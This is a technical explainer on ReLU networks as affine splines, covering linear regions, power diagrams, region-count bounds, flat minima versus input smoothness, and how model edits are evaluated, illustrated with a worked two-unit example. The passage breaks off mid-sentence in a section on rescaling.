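# Piecewise affine regions in neural networks: what they imply for flat minima, generalisation and editing

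## Background: piecewise affine networks, flatness, generalisation and edits

A piecewise affine network is a neural network that divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each. If the overall function is also continuous, it is called an affine spline. Any network built from ReLU units, the most common kind in deep learning, computes an affine spline. An image classifier with millions of weights and ReLU units is therefore a very large collection of affine pieces joined at their edges, up to the final step that turns its scores into probabilities.

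Researchers study these pieces partly in the hope of predicting how well a network will do on data it was not trained on, and what else will change if someone adjusts its weights to correct one mistake. An older line of work approaches the first question by examining how steeply the training loss rises around the trained weights. Researchers in this area prefer flat minima, where the loss hardly rises at all. The two literatures share several terms and some mathematics, but the pieces are regions of input space, while flat minima are in weight space.

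### Layers, loss and curvature

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes a layer as two operations. The layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result to give the output of one unit. For a ReLU (rectified linear unit), that function is relu(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero. A deep network chains many such layers. The affine spline account does not fully cover transformers, the architecture behind language models, though transformers contain networks of this kind as building blocks.

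The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training data, for instance the average squared difference. Its gradient is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the weights and biases. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights and biases. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second partial derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvectors. Sharpness means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian unless another measure is named.

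Test error is the error on data kept out of training, and the generalisation gap is the difference between test error and training error. A network that does equally badly on both sets has a high test error but a gap of zero. Modern networks are often large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, so, as Balestriero and colleagues point out, they differ in how they behave away from the training points.

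### A network with two units

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the network

y = relu(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) + relu(2·x1 − x2).

The first unit, A, switches on across the line x1 + 2·x2 = 1, which runs from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0). The second unit, B, switches on across the line x2 = 2·x1, which runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). The lines cross at (0.2, 0.4) and cut the unit square into four regions, one for each activation pattern (combination of units on and off).

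| Unit A | Unit B | Output y in the region | Share of the square | A point inside, and its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3·x1 + x2 − 1 | 55% | (0.9, 0.9): 2.6 |
| on | off | x1 + 2·x2 − 1 | 20% | (0.1, 0.9): 0.9 |
| off | on | 2·x1 − x2 | 20% | (0.5, 0.1): 0.9 |
| off | off | 0 | 5% | (0.1, 0.3): 0 |

At (0.9, 0.9), unit A gives 0.9 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.7 and unit B gives 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, for a total of 2.6. The region's affine formula gives the same number directly, as 2.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 2.6. It is hard to judge by eye which region a point belongs to. At (0.9, 0.1), A's sum is 0.1, just above zero, so both units are on and the output is 1.8, even though the point is far enough into the corner that A looks as if it should be off.

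The pieces join without a jump because a unit contributes exactly zero on the line where it switches. The slope changes only on these lines. It goes from (2, −1) in the region where B alone is on to (3, 1) in the region where both units are on. The difference, (1, 2), is the pair of weights leading into unit A.

Here there are four activation patterns and four affine pieces, so it makes no difference which of them one counts. That agreement is a convenience of the example. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Some go by the activation pattern and others by the function alone, and in a small network of six units the count runs from three to seven depending on the choice. The definition adopted here goes by the function: a linear region is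 a connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. (The word "linear" in that phrase is a habit of the field. The pieces are affine.)

### Three things called "flat" or "linear"

An affine piece is "flat" in the sense that it does not bend, but it may still be steep. The output is exactly affine both in the region where the two example units are on and in the small region where they are off. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3 in the first region and leaves it unchanged in the second.

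Input-space smoothness is a separate property that describes how fast the output changes as the input moves. A smooth classifier keeps the same prediction when an image is slightly perturbed. Smoothness can be measured by the size of the slope within a region or by how much the slope jumps at the boundaries, and a network may be smooth by one measure but not the other.

Flat minima are defined in weight space, where the weights move and the data stay fixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual intuition that a minimum is flat if the error is roughly the same across a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise. The paper also notes that the literature has never settled on one definition. Some definitions use the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, some use the worst loss within a small ball, and others use the Hessian's largest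 eigenvalue or its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) treats the trace as the classical choice.

The two-unit network shows how poorly flatness in weight space can reflect the function the network computes. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the training set is the single point (0.9, 0.9) with target 2.6, which the network fits exactly. Every weight and bias is adjustable, including the outgoing weights that multiply each unit's output, both equal to 1 so far. With one training point and zero error, the Hessian of the loss has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 8.94, which is the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to all these parameters.

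Suppose we multiply unit A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Since relu(10u) = 10·relu(u), the output is the same at every input. The regions, slopes and test error therefore do not change, but the sharpness becomes about 292. This operation is called rescaling. Dinh and colleagues used it to prove that a ReLU network at a minimum with non-zero Hessian can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes.

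Networks that compute nearly the same function can differ in flatness even without deliberate rescaling, as an experiment in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (Cicek and Soatto, 2018) illustrates. Cicek and Soatto trained three ReLU networks with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per layer on a toy problem of two interlocking half-moons, using a method that rewards input smoothness. All three learned overlapping decision boundaries and gave almost identical outputs. They then moved the weights uphill on the loss in small steps, and the larger the network, the more steps it took before the loss visibly rose. Counting steps at one fixed step size is a rough measure of flatness, but one clear case is enough to refute the idea that equal smoothness in the input means equal flatness in the weights.

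A low-slope region can also be flat in all three senses and still fit the data poorly. At (0.1, 0.3) both example units are off, and no small change to the weights moves the output from zero. If the target there were 1, the loss on that point would be 0.5, with zero gradient and zero curvature. This is why the definition of a flat minimum requires low loss as well as low sharpness.

People conflate these ideas partly because the vocabulary is inconsistent. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) uses "sharpness" for the rate at which the function's derivatives with respect to its input grow with their order. This measure does not carry over directly to piecewise affine networks, because every derivative of the output beyond the first is zero inside a linear region; Poschl's half-moon tests used smooth tanh units. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying,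 2021) defines "flatness" as the trace of the Hessian, so a larger flatness in that paper means a sharper minimum.

The better reason is that the first layer links weight space to input space by multiplying its weights by the input. Ma and Ying built their analysis on that product. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, x is the input, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to W·x, then the gradient of the output with respect to W is g·xᵀ, and its gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ·g. Both contain g, so if g is small, the output responds weakly to changes in the first-layer weights and, provided W is not too large, to changes in the input. Ma and Ying found that the two kinds of gradient were strongly correlated in trained image classifiers. Bounds on the slope of the learned function follow from the same identity.

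The proviso about W is needed because rescaling a unit can change g without changing the input slope. In the example at (0.9, 0.9), g is (1, 1) and the input slope is (3, 1). Rescaling unit A changes g to (0.1, 1) and makes A's row of W ten times larger, so the slope stays (3, 1).

### What an edit is, and how to judge one

An edit is a deliberate change to a trained network meant to alter its output on chosen inputs. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) formalises editing as a function that takes the network's parameters and a constraint, such as "this image must get this label", and returns new parameters that satisfy the constraint. In most architectures each prediction depends on all the parameters, so fixing one output can change others.

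They measured how much edits disturbed a standard image classifier with a test error of 6.3%. In each of 1,000 trials, they forced one test image to take a randomly chosen label. Plain gradient descent succeeded in 98.8% of trials, usually within a few steps, but a single edit changed the error on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. Using a different update rule on only one block of layers reduced this change to 1.77 points. The damage fell mostly on images of the same class as the edited one.

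Three tests for model edits have become standard. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a language model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her.

- **Success on the target.** After the edit, the model answers "Boris Johnson" to the question used to make the edit.
- **Locality.** Its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, stay as they were.
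- **Reach.** It also gives the new answer to "Who is the UK PM?", a wording that the edit did not use.

Papers use different names for these measures. Mitchell and colleagues call success "reliability" and reach "generality". *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which covers repairs with guarantees, reports efficacy, generalisation and drawdown, where drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unlike the repaired ones. The word "reach" avoids confusion with generalisation in the ordinary sense, which is how well the whole network performs on new data. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) restates the three measures, and *ROSE* (2026) applies them to models that take images as well as text.

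An edit can easily pass two of these tests and fail the third. A lookup table that intercepts the one problematic question and returns the right answer succeeds on the target and leaves other answers unchanged, but it has no reach because it misses paraphrases. A model that answers "Boris Johnson" to every question succeeds on the target and its paraphrases, but it has no locality because it gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

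Locality scores also depend on the metric. Mitchell and colleagues compare the model's full probabilities before and after the edit, so a change in confidence counts even if the top answer stays the same. *ROSE* measures how often the output on unrelated inputs is exactly the same as before. Drawdown measures only the change in accuracy, so an edit that breaks ten correct answers and fixes ten wrong ones has a drawdown of zero despite changing twenty outputs.

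### What regions and flatness might predict

Can we use a network's regions, or the flatness of its minimum, to predict how it will generalise or respond to an edit?

For generalisation, there is at least a worked-out argument, which Miyagawa (2026) summarises in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*. It goes from flatness in weight space to smoothness in input space, and then to a bound on the error on new data, assuming the training points cover the data distribution well. Rescaling is an obvious problem for the first step. Smoothness does not guarantee low error either. Among 40 networks that Poschl trained on half-moon data with clean labels, the input-space measure had no significant correlation with test error. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, also found that image classifiers trained with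 common safeguards against overfitting often ended in sharper minima than those without, yet generalised better. Their sharpness measures were designed to withstand layer-wise rescaling, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not invalidate that result.

The link between flatness and local edits is not well established. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, which resembles locality. But the training loss is only an average over the training inputs, and an edit large enough to flip an answer may be too large for flatness to apply. The regions show more concretely how far an edit can reach. In the two-unit network, unit A is on over three quarters of the square, so a correction at (0.9, 0.9) made through A's weights can disturb outputs across all of that area.

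Reach is harder, because whether the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" should change along with the answer to the original question depends on what the words mean, and neither the partition nor the Hessian contains that information. Geometry can help with reach only if training has already made the outputs for related inputs change together under an edit.

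## What is proved about how networks divide their input space

The weights and biases of a ReLU network determine its regions exactly. Theorems establish where each layer's boundaries lie, how many regions an architecture can have at most, and roughly how many a network with random weights has. Much less has been proved for trained networks, and researchers mostly count the regions.

### Units as max-affine splines

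A max-affine spline is a function that takes the largest of several affine functions at each input. If the affine functions have slopes a1 to aR and offsets c1 to cR, then

z(x) = max(a1·x + c1, a2·x + c2, …, aR·x + cR).

A ReLU unit is the maximum of R = 2 affine functions, one of which is zero. The absolute value, max(−u, u), also has R = 2. Max-pooling, which many image networks use to keep only the largest value in each small patch, is also a maximum of affine functions.

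Fitting an ordinary spline means choosing both the slopes and the knots, where one piece meets the next. In a max-affine spline, the slopes and offsets determine the boundaries, which lie wherever two of the affine functions tie for largest. Training that adjusts the slopes and offsets therefore also changes the partition.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, call a layer of such units a max-affine spline operator and prove that any composition of these layers is an affine spline. The theorem covers plain, convolutional and residual networks. A single max-affine spline is always convex, meaning that it only bends upwards, but a deep network usually is not, because its later layers contain negative weights. A ReLU network would be convex if every weight after the first layer were non-negative.

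Conversely, a ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise affine function of d inputs with at most log2(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, according to a proof cited in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023). So knowing only that a network is an affine spline tells us almost nothing about what it has learned.

To find the affine function in a given region, take a network with one layer of ReLU units and an affine output layer:

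f(x) = W2·relu(W1·x + b1) + b2.

At an input x, let D[x] be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by D[x] has the same effect at x as applying the ReLUs, so

f(x) = W2·D[x]·(W1·x + b1) + b2 = A[x]·x + b[x],

where A[x] = W2·D[x]·W1 and b[x] = W2·D[x]·b1 + b2. The matrix D[x] changes only when a unit switches, which makes A and b constant within a region. In the two-unit network from the background, only unit B is on at (0.5, 0.1), so D[x] deletes unit A's row and leaves A[x] = (2, −1) and b[x] = 0.

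Each additional layer contributes another pair of factors, so with two hidden layers, A[x] = W3·D2[x]·W2·D1[x]·W1. In a residual network, where a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, each factor D·W becomes D·W plus the matrix of the skip connection.

In a classifier, each row of A[x] corresponds to one class. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe the row as a template. The network's score for the class is the inner product of the template with the input, plus an offset. All inputs in one region share templates.

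### One layer makes a power diagram

A Voronoi tiling divides space by assigning each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram is a weighted version that subtracts each centre's own fixed number from the squared distance to that centre before comparing, so a larger number enlarges that centre's region. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019), Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues proved that each layer's partition of its own input is a power diagram. They call the centres centroids and the subtracted numbers radii, though these radii can be negative.

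The proof for one unit comes down to completing a square. For an affine piece with slope a and offset c,

‖x − a‖² − (‖a‖² + 2c) = ‖x‖² − 2(a·x + c).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every piece, so the piece with the largest a·x + c also has the smallest left-hand side. The centroid is therefore a, and the radius is ‖a‖² + 2c.

For a whole layer, each cell corresponds to one choice of piece per unit. The units choose independently, so the combination that maximises every unit's value also maximises their sum. The cell's centroid is the sum of the chosen slopes, and its radius is the squared length of that sum plus twice the sum of the chosen offsets. In the two-unit network this gives four centroids:

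| Units on | Centroid | Radius | Squared distance from (0.9, 0.9), minus radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.62 |
| A only | (1, 2) | 3 | −1.78 |
| B only | (2, −1) | 5 | −0.18 |
| A and B | (3, 1) | 8 | −3.58 |

The smallest entry in the last column is the one for both units, which are indeed both on at (0.9, 0.9).

Two consequences matter for editing. The cells are convex polytopes, meaning they have flat sides and no dents. Changing one unit's weights also moves the centroid of every cell in which that unit is on, as Balestriero and colleagues point out. For instance, editing unit A moves the centroids (1, 2) and (3, 1).

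We can infer little from the centroids themselves. Rescaling unit A by 10 moves the centroid (1, 2) to (10, 20) and raises its radius from 3 to 480, but leaves all four cells unchanged. A centroid is also not a typical member of its cell. For each layer of image classifiers, Balestriero and colleagues computed the centroid of the cell containing a picture of a horse. In deeper layers, the centroids looked less like a horse and eventually fell outside the cell.

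### Later layers add boundaries that bend

Inside one cell of the first layer, the layer's output is an affine function of the input. A second-layer unit's pre-activation, the sum it computes before its ReLU, is therefore also affine there, so the unit switches along a flat boundary. The affine function is different in the neighbouring cell, so the boundary changes angle where it crosses into that cell, but it stays connected because the network is continuous.

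*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls these boundaries bent hyperplanes and proves that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a unit's boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Each new layer thus subdivides the existing cells, and the subdivision within each cell is again a power diagram.

Feeding the two-unit network's output y into a third unit, C, with output relu(1 − y), makes the network deeper. Unit C switches on or off where y = 1. This boundary follows the line x1 + 2·x2 = 2 where only A is on, 3·x1 + x2 = 2 where both A and B are on, and 2·x1 − x2 = 1 where only B is on. The pieces form one path from (0, 1) through (0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2) to (0.5, 0), which bends first at B's boundary and then at A's.

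The path cuts three of the four old regions in two, which makes seven activation regions (sets of inputs that share an activation pattern) but only five linear regions. The output is zero wherever C is off, so three of the activation regions merge into one linear region, which has two dents where C's boundary bends. Hanin and Rolnick proved that activation regions are always convex and that there are at least as many of them as linear regions. They also proved that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so in practice the two counts are usually close. Most of the theorems below are about activation regions.

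### The largest possible number of regions

With one hidden layer, counting regions is a classical problem about hyperplanes, the flat boundaries that become points on a line and lines in a plane. If n hyperplanes in d dimensions are in general position, they cut the space into

(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose d)

regions. General position means that any k of them, for k up to d, meet in a set of dimension d − k, and that no more than d of them meet at all. Randomly drawn hyperplanes satisfy this with probability one. The two-unit network has n = 2 and d = 2, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. When n is much larger than d the total is close to n^d/d!, and when n is at most d it is 2^n. Hyperplanes in any other arrangement make fewer regions.

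On a line, then, one layer of 20 ReLU units gives at most 21 pieces. Depth can do much better with the same 20 units. Consider the tent map

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Each half of the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A second tent map applied to the result therefore folds each half again, giving four pieces. Ten tent maps in a row use 20 ReLUs and give 2^10 = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1.

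Montúfar and colleagues (2014) turned this folding idea into a general bound. For d inputs and hidden layers of widths n1 to nL, all at least d, they proved that some choice of weights produces at least

⌊n1/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n(L−1)/d⌋^d × [(nL choose 0) + … + (nL choose d)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each layer before the last folds the input space onto itself ⌊n/d⌋ times along every axis, and the last layer then cuts all the folded copies at once. For ten layers of two units on a line, the bound is 2^9 × 3 = 1,536. That beats the tent maps because the last layer cuts each of 512 copies into three pieces, where a tent would only fold it in two.

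The bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Goujon and colleagues showed that this also holds for arbitrary piecewise affine activation functions. A ReLU network with N units has at most 2^N activation regions, because its units have only 2^N possible on/off patterns.

These large counts need carefully coordinated weights. If we halve the height of every tent, each layer after the first receives only inputs of at most 0.5, which it passes on unchanged, so ten layers produce two pieces instead of 1,024. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that smaller, random changes also destroyed most of the structure in a similar sawtooth network, which makes 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases.

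### The number to expect

Hanin and Rolnick proved that, in a network with random weights at initialisation, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, however the units are arranged in layers. So in a typical network with random weights, each layer does not multiply the number of regions by some factor greater than one, which would give a deep network exponentially many.

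For a network with a one-dimensional input, a new piece starts only where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. For one unit to create many pieces, its pre-activation must oscillate many times, and its bias must fall within the range of those oscillations. With moderate slopes and a random bias, we should expect only a few crossings per unit.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved that for networks with one input and standard random weights, the ratio of the expected number of breakpoints to the number of units tends to one as the layers become infinitely wide. A first-layer unit switches at exactly one point on the line. A unit in any later layer switches at a random number of points, which also averages exactly one over the whole line. A breakpoint can vanish before the output if every unit in the next layer is off there, but the chance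 of this is negligible in a wide layer.

For more than one input, the theorem in Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* applies to networks with N units, d inputs and random weights and biases. It requires that the units' gradients with respect to the input stay bounded on average and that the biases are not too concentrated around particular values. In any sufficiently large cube, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is then at most

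(K·N)^d / d! when N is at least d,

where the constant K depends on the bounds for the gradients and biases. Apart from K, this is what one layer of N units would give.

A network can have far fewer regions at initialisation than its architecture allows. Hanin and Rolnick found that a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units had about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at initialisation, which is about as many as a single layer of 96 units would make. Montúfar and colleagues proved a bound which implies that, with some setting of its weights, the same three-layer network has at least 34.7 million.

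The theorem's guarantee is weakest for the deep, narrow networks that come closest to the exponential maximum, because depth can enter the bound through K. For standard initialisation, the gradient bound depends on the sum of 1/width over the layers, which is small for wide networks but equals 5 for ten layers of two units. The theorem is also uninformative when N is no larger than the input dimension d, because the bound is then 2^N, which holds for every network. This is the case for a classifier with 192 units on the 784-pixel digit images of MNIST, a standard test set. For such networks, the informative results are about lines and planes through the input space, where d is 1 or 2.

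Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that the proof also doesn't ensure that K stays moderate during training, but they argue from experiments that it usually does. In their MNIST classifiers, the number of regions along a line stayed within a small factor of the number of units over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), dipping early in training and recovering later.

### Why a large count says little about test error

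In a network with one hidden layer, the total number of activation regions does not help predict test error because, with the numbers of units and inputs fixed, almost every choice of weights gives the same total. For example, a layer of 100 units with two inputs has 5,051 regions before training, after training, and after training on random labels.

In deeper networks, the number of regions along a line can vary, but it has varied little in experiments so far. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST after randomising various fractions of the labels. Networks trained on more random labels had slightly more regions, but the count stayed near 96, the number of units. Memorising random labels does not help a network classify new images, so these networks must have differed greatly in test error despite having nearly the same number of regions. The slight rise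 may reflect a real link between regions and memorisation, but it is too small to be a useful predictor of test error.

Learning theory uses maximum region counts in proofs that bound the VC dimension, the largest number of points that an architecture could label in every possible way. But the maximum depends only on the architecture, so two networks with the same architecture have the same maximum, even if one classifies new images well and the other has memorised noise.

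The number of regions also doesn't show where the regions are or what the network computes in them, which are the two things that matter most for a prediction. Multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 makes every slope 1,000 times steeper without adding a region. A thousand tiny regions far from any realistic input add as much to the count as a thousand between two training images. Local complexity, the density of region boundaries near the data, accounts for location but not for slope.

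### Computing regions exactly

Finding the region around one input, and the distance to its nearest boundary, takes little computation. A forward pass gives the activation pattern, and backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives A[x]. Each unit's ratio is the absolute value of its pre-activation divided by the length of that pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input, and the smallest ratio is the distance to the nearest activation boundary. At (0.9, 0.9) in the two-unit network, the ratio is 1.7/√5 = 0.76 for unit A and 0.9/√5 = 0.40 for unit B, so any input less than 0.40 away is in the same region.

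Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights, the average distance to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. Boundaries may therefore be much closer to a typical input in larger networks, but the average distance cannot be exponentially small, as it might be if a line through the input space were divided into exponentially many pieces.

Mapping all the regions that a two-dimensional slice meets is also feasible. The map from a point's two coordinates in the slice to the full input is affine, so absorbing it into the first layer gives an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs. Hanin and Rolnick start with the polygon of interest and add the units one by one, from the first layer to the last. The new unit's pre-activation is affine within each existing polygon, so it is enough to check its sign at the corners. If the signs differ, the unit splits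 the polygon.

SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) computes and draws such slices exactly. The restriction to a slice matters because a plane through three MNIST images contains those images and blends of them, but hardly any other realistic digits.

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, enumerate regions in the full input space, within a box that the user chooses. Their method uses linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) to find which units' hyperplanes cross the current region. It then moves between neighbouring cells until it finds no new ones, and repeats the search inside each cell for the next layer. They proved that this finds every region in the box. For one trained layer of 64 units, they counted 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. The hyperplane formula allows up to 8,303,633 for five inputs, but many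 may lie outside the box, whose sides run from −1 to 1.

Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions. However, they kept the width of each layer fixed, so their deeper networks also had more units. Their tables happen to include three ways of arranging 64 units, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Arrangement of 64 units | Regions with 3 inputs | Regions with 4 inputs |
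|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| Two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| Four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

With three inputs the deepest network has the fewest regions, and with four inputs there is no clear trend. The counts come from two separate experiments, with one figure per configuration, so the differences may mean little. Still, the counts fit Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of units matters more than depth. Montúfar and colleagues' bound shows that some choice of weights gives a network with three inputs and four layers of 16 units more than 1.3 billion regions.

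Random sampling may take less computation, but it can miss many regions. It draws many inputs and counts the different activation patterns that appear. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) compared it with an exact search on single layers with random weights, giving both methods the same computing time. With 128 units, sampling found every region when there were two input dimensions, but about 35% when there were eight. It tends to miss small regions, which biases any statistic that depends on them, such as the volume of the smallest region.

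The running time of the exact search grows only linearly with the number of regions and the number of inputs, but the number of regions can be enormous. For AffineLens, the worst-case running time with d inputs and L layers of width w grows roughly as w^(dL+1), which is infeasible with 784 inputs.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region they identified. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for counting the solutions of a large class of other problems, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Deciding whether such a network has more than one region is easy, but with two or more hidden layers it becomes NP-hard, so unless P = NP there is no fast general test for whether a deep network is a single affine function. Under similar assumptions, no fast algorithm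 can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. For three of the six definitions, an algorithm can count the regions using a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponentially long.

These are worst-case results. With one hidden layer, the formula gives the count immediately when the hyperplanes are in general position, so the hard cases must include hyperplanes that are parallel or meet in unusual ways. Trained weights seldom produce such arrangements. Deeper networks have no comparable formula, so in general an exact count requires some form of search.

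## What flat minima imply for the shape of the learned function

In the introduction to *Deep Neural Networks*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2017) say they will prove "the equivalence between flat minima and spline smoothness", but none of the paper's first eleven theorems concerns flat minima. The equivalence would require every flat minimum to compute a smooth function and every minimum that computes a smooth function to be flat. For squared loss, a version of the first claim is true at the training inputs, but the second claim is false for ReLU networks.

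### What the 2017 paper proves

Balestriero and Baraniuk describe flatness informally, in terms of the generalisation gap G, measured in accuracy. A minimum is flat if G barely changes when the weights shift slightly, and sharp if G changes by much more than the weights do. The usual definition uses the training loss instead. The paper also describes flat regions from the outset as places where networks generalise well, so its account partly assumes the link between flatness and generalisation.

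Read literally, this definition makes almost every network flat. Accuracy on a finite set of examples changes only when a prediction flips. Unless an example lies exactly on a decision boundary, a small enough shift in the weights flips nothing, so G stays constant whatever function the network computes. The definition can distinguish flat networks from others only if it specifies the size of the shift, which the paper doesn't do.

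One of the theorems gives the templates (the rows of A[x]) that minimise cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, ignoring the biases. It assumes that every input x has length 1 and that the squared lengths of the C templates at each input add up to at most K. The unique best templates are √((C−1)K/C)·x for the correct class and −√(K/(C(C−1)))·x for each of the others. With ten classes and K = 1, these are about 0.95x and −0.11x.

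The proof chooses the templates at each input freely, but in a real network one set of weights produces the templates for all inputs. Balestriero and Baraniuk assume that a sufficiently complex network still comes close to the optimum. More importantly for the equivalence claim, the cap K already limits the slope at the training inputs, so the theorem assumes some smoothness rather than deriving it from flatness.

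Another result does bound smoothness. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that produces it. Balestriero and Baraniuk bound it by multiplying together a bound for each layer. For a weight matrix, the bound is the matrix's norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its bound can be 1, although they allow a larger one.

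In the two-unit network from the background, the first weight matrix has norm √5 and the output weights have norm √2. Their product, √10 or 3.16, is an upper bound on the network's slope, and here it equals the length of the steepest slope, (3, 1). If we rescale unit A by 10, the bound rises to 22.5 although the function stays the same. The bound depends on the size of the weights, not on the curvature of the loss.

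### From weight gradients to input slopes

The sound part of the link starts from the Hessian. Take a network with one output f and n training examples, and let the loss be half the average squared error. Write ∇θf for the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights and biases. The Hessian is then

H = (1/n)·Σ [∇θf(xᵢ)·∇θf(xᵢ)ᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇²θf(xᵢ)].

If the network fits every target exactly, each error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero and the second term disappears. The Hessian is then the average of the outer products of the output's weight gradients. (The derivatives must exist, so no training input may lie exactly where a unit switches.) Its trace is the average squared length of those gradients. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, also limits each gradient separately, because the curvature in the direction of ∇θf(xᵢ) is at least ‖∇θf(xᵢ)‖²/n. Hence

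‖∇θf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ n·λ.

At a flat minimum, then, small changes to the weights have little effect on the outputs at the training inputs. To turn this into a statement about changes to the input, Ma and Ying use the first-layer identity from the background. The weight gradient g·xᵀ has length ‖g‖·‖x‖, and the input gradient Wᵀ·g has length at most ‖W‖·‖g‖. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖∇_W f(xᵢ)‖ / ‖xᵢ‖.

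The bound holds at any depth because the later layers affect it only through g. It is weak for inputs close to zero, but first-layer biases fix this. The gradient with respect to those biases is g itself, and including it replaces ‖xᵢ‖ with √(‖xᵢ‖² + 1).

At (0.9, 0.9) in the two-unit network, ‖W‖ is 2.24, the first-layer weight gradient has length 1.8 and the input has length 1.27. These give a bound of 3.16, which equals the true length of the slope. Using sharpness replaces 1.8 with √8.94 and loosens the bound to 5.25, because sharpness also includes the gradients of the biases and outgoing weights. After we rescale unit A by 10, the first-layer bound is 22.5 and the sharpness bound is about 300. Both still hold, but they are far above the slope's length of 3.16.

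The argument also depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, a classifier can reach a flat part of the loss by becoming more confident. For a two-class classifier with one weight w, a score of w·x and one correctly labelled example at x = 1, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Raising w from 1 to 10 makes the function steeper but reduces the curvature of the loss from 0.197 to 0.000045.

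### What can happen between training points

The slope is constant inside a linear region, so a bound on the slope at a training input holds throughout the region containing that input. The function can be arbitrarily steep in regions that contain no training input.

The tent map from the previous section, t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5), gives a simple example. Feed it into one more unit:

f(x) = v·relu(t(x) − 0.5).

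Let the training inputs be 0 and 1, both with target 0. The tent map is zero at both, so the last unit is off, the output is 0 and the fit is exact. A small change to the weights or biases leaves the last unit off at both inputs, so the loss does not change and the sharpness is zero.

Between 0.25 and 0.75, however, the last unit is on. With v = 1,000, the output rises to 500 at x = 0.5, halfway between the two training points, then falls back, with slopes of 2,000 and −2,000. The function has this spike even though the minimum is as flat as a minimum can be.

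To rule out such spikes, we must either assume that the training data cover the relevant inputs densely enough or restrict the network. Ma and Ying's bounds on test error rely on assumptions about the data distribution. The results below on stable minima restrict the network to one hidden layer, where a unit cannot switch on and then off again within an interval.

### Rescaling refutes the equivalence

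Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument rules out the other half of the equivalence, and a network with a single unit is enough to show it. Let

f(x) = v·relu(w·x),

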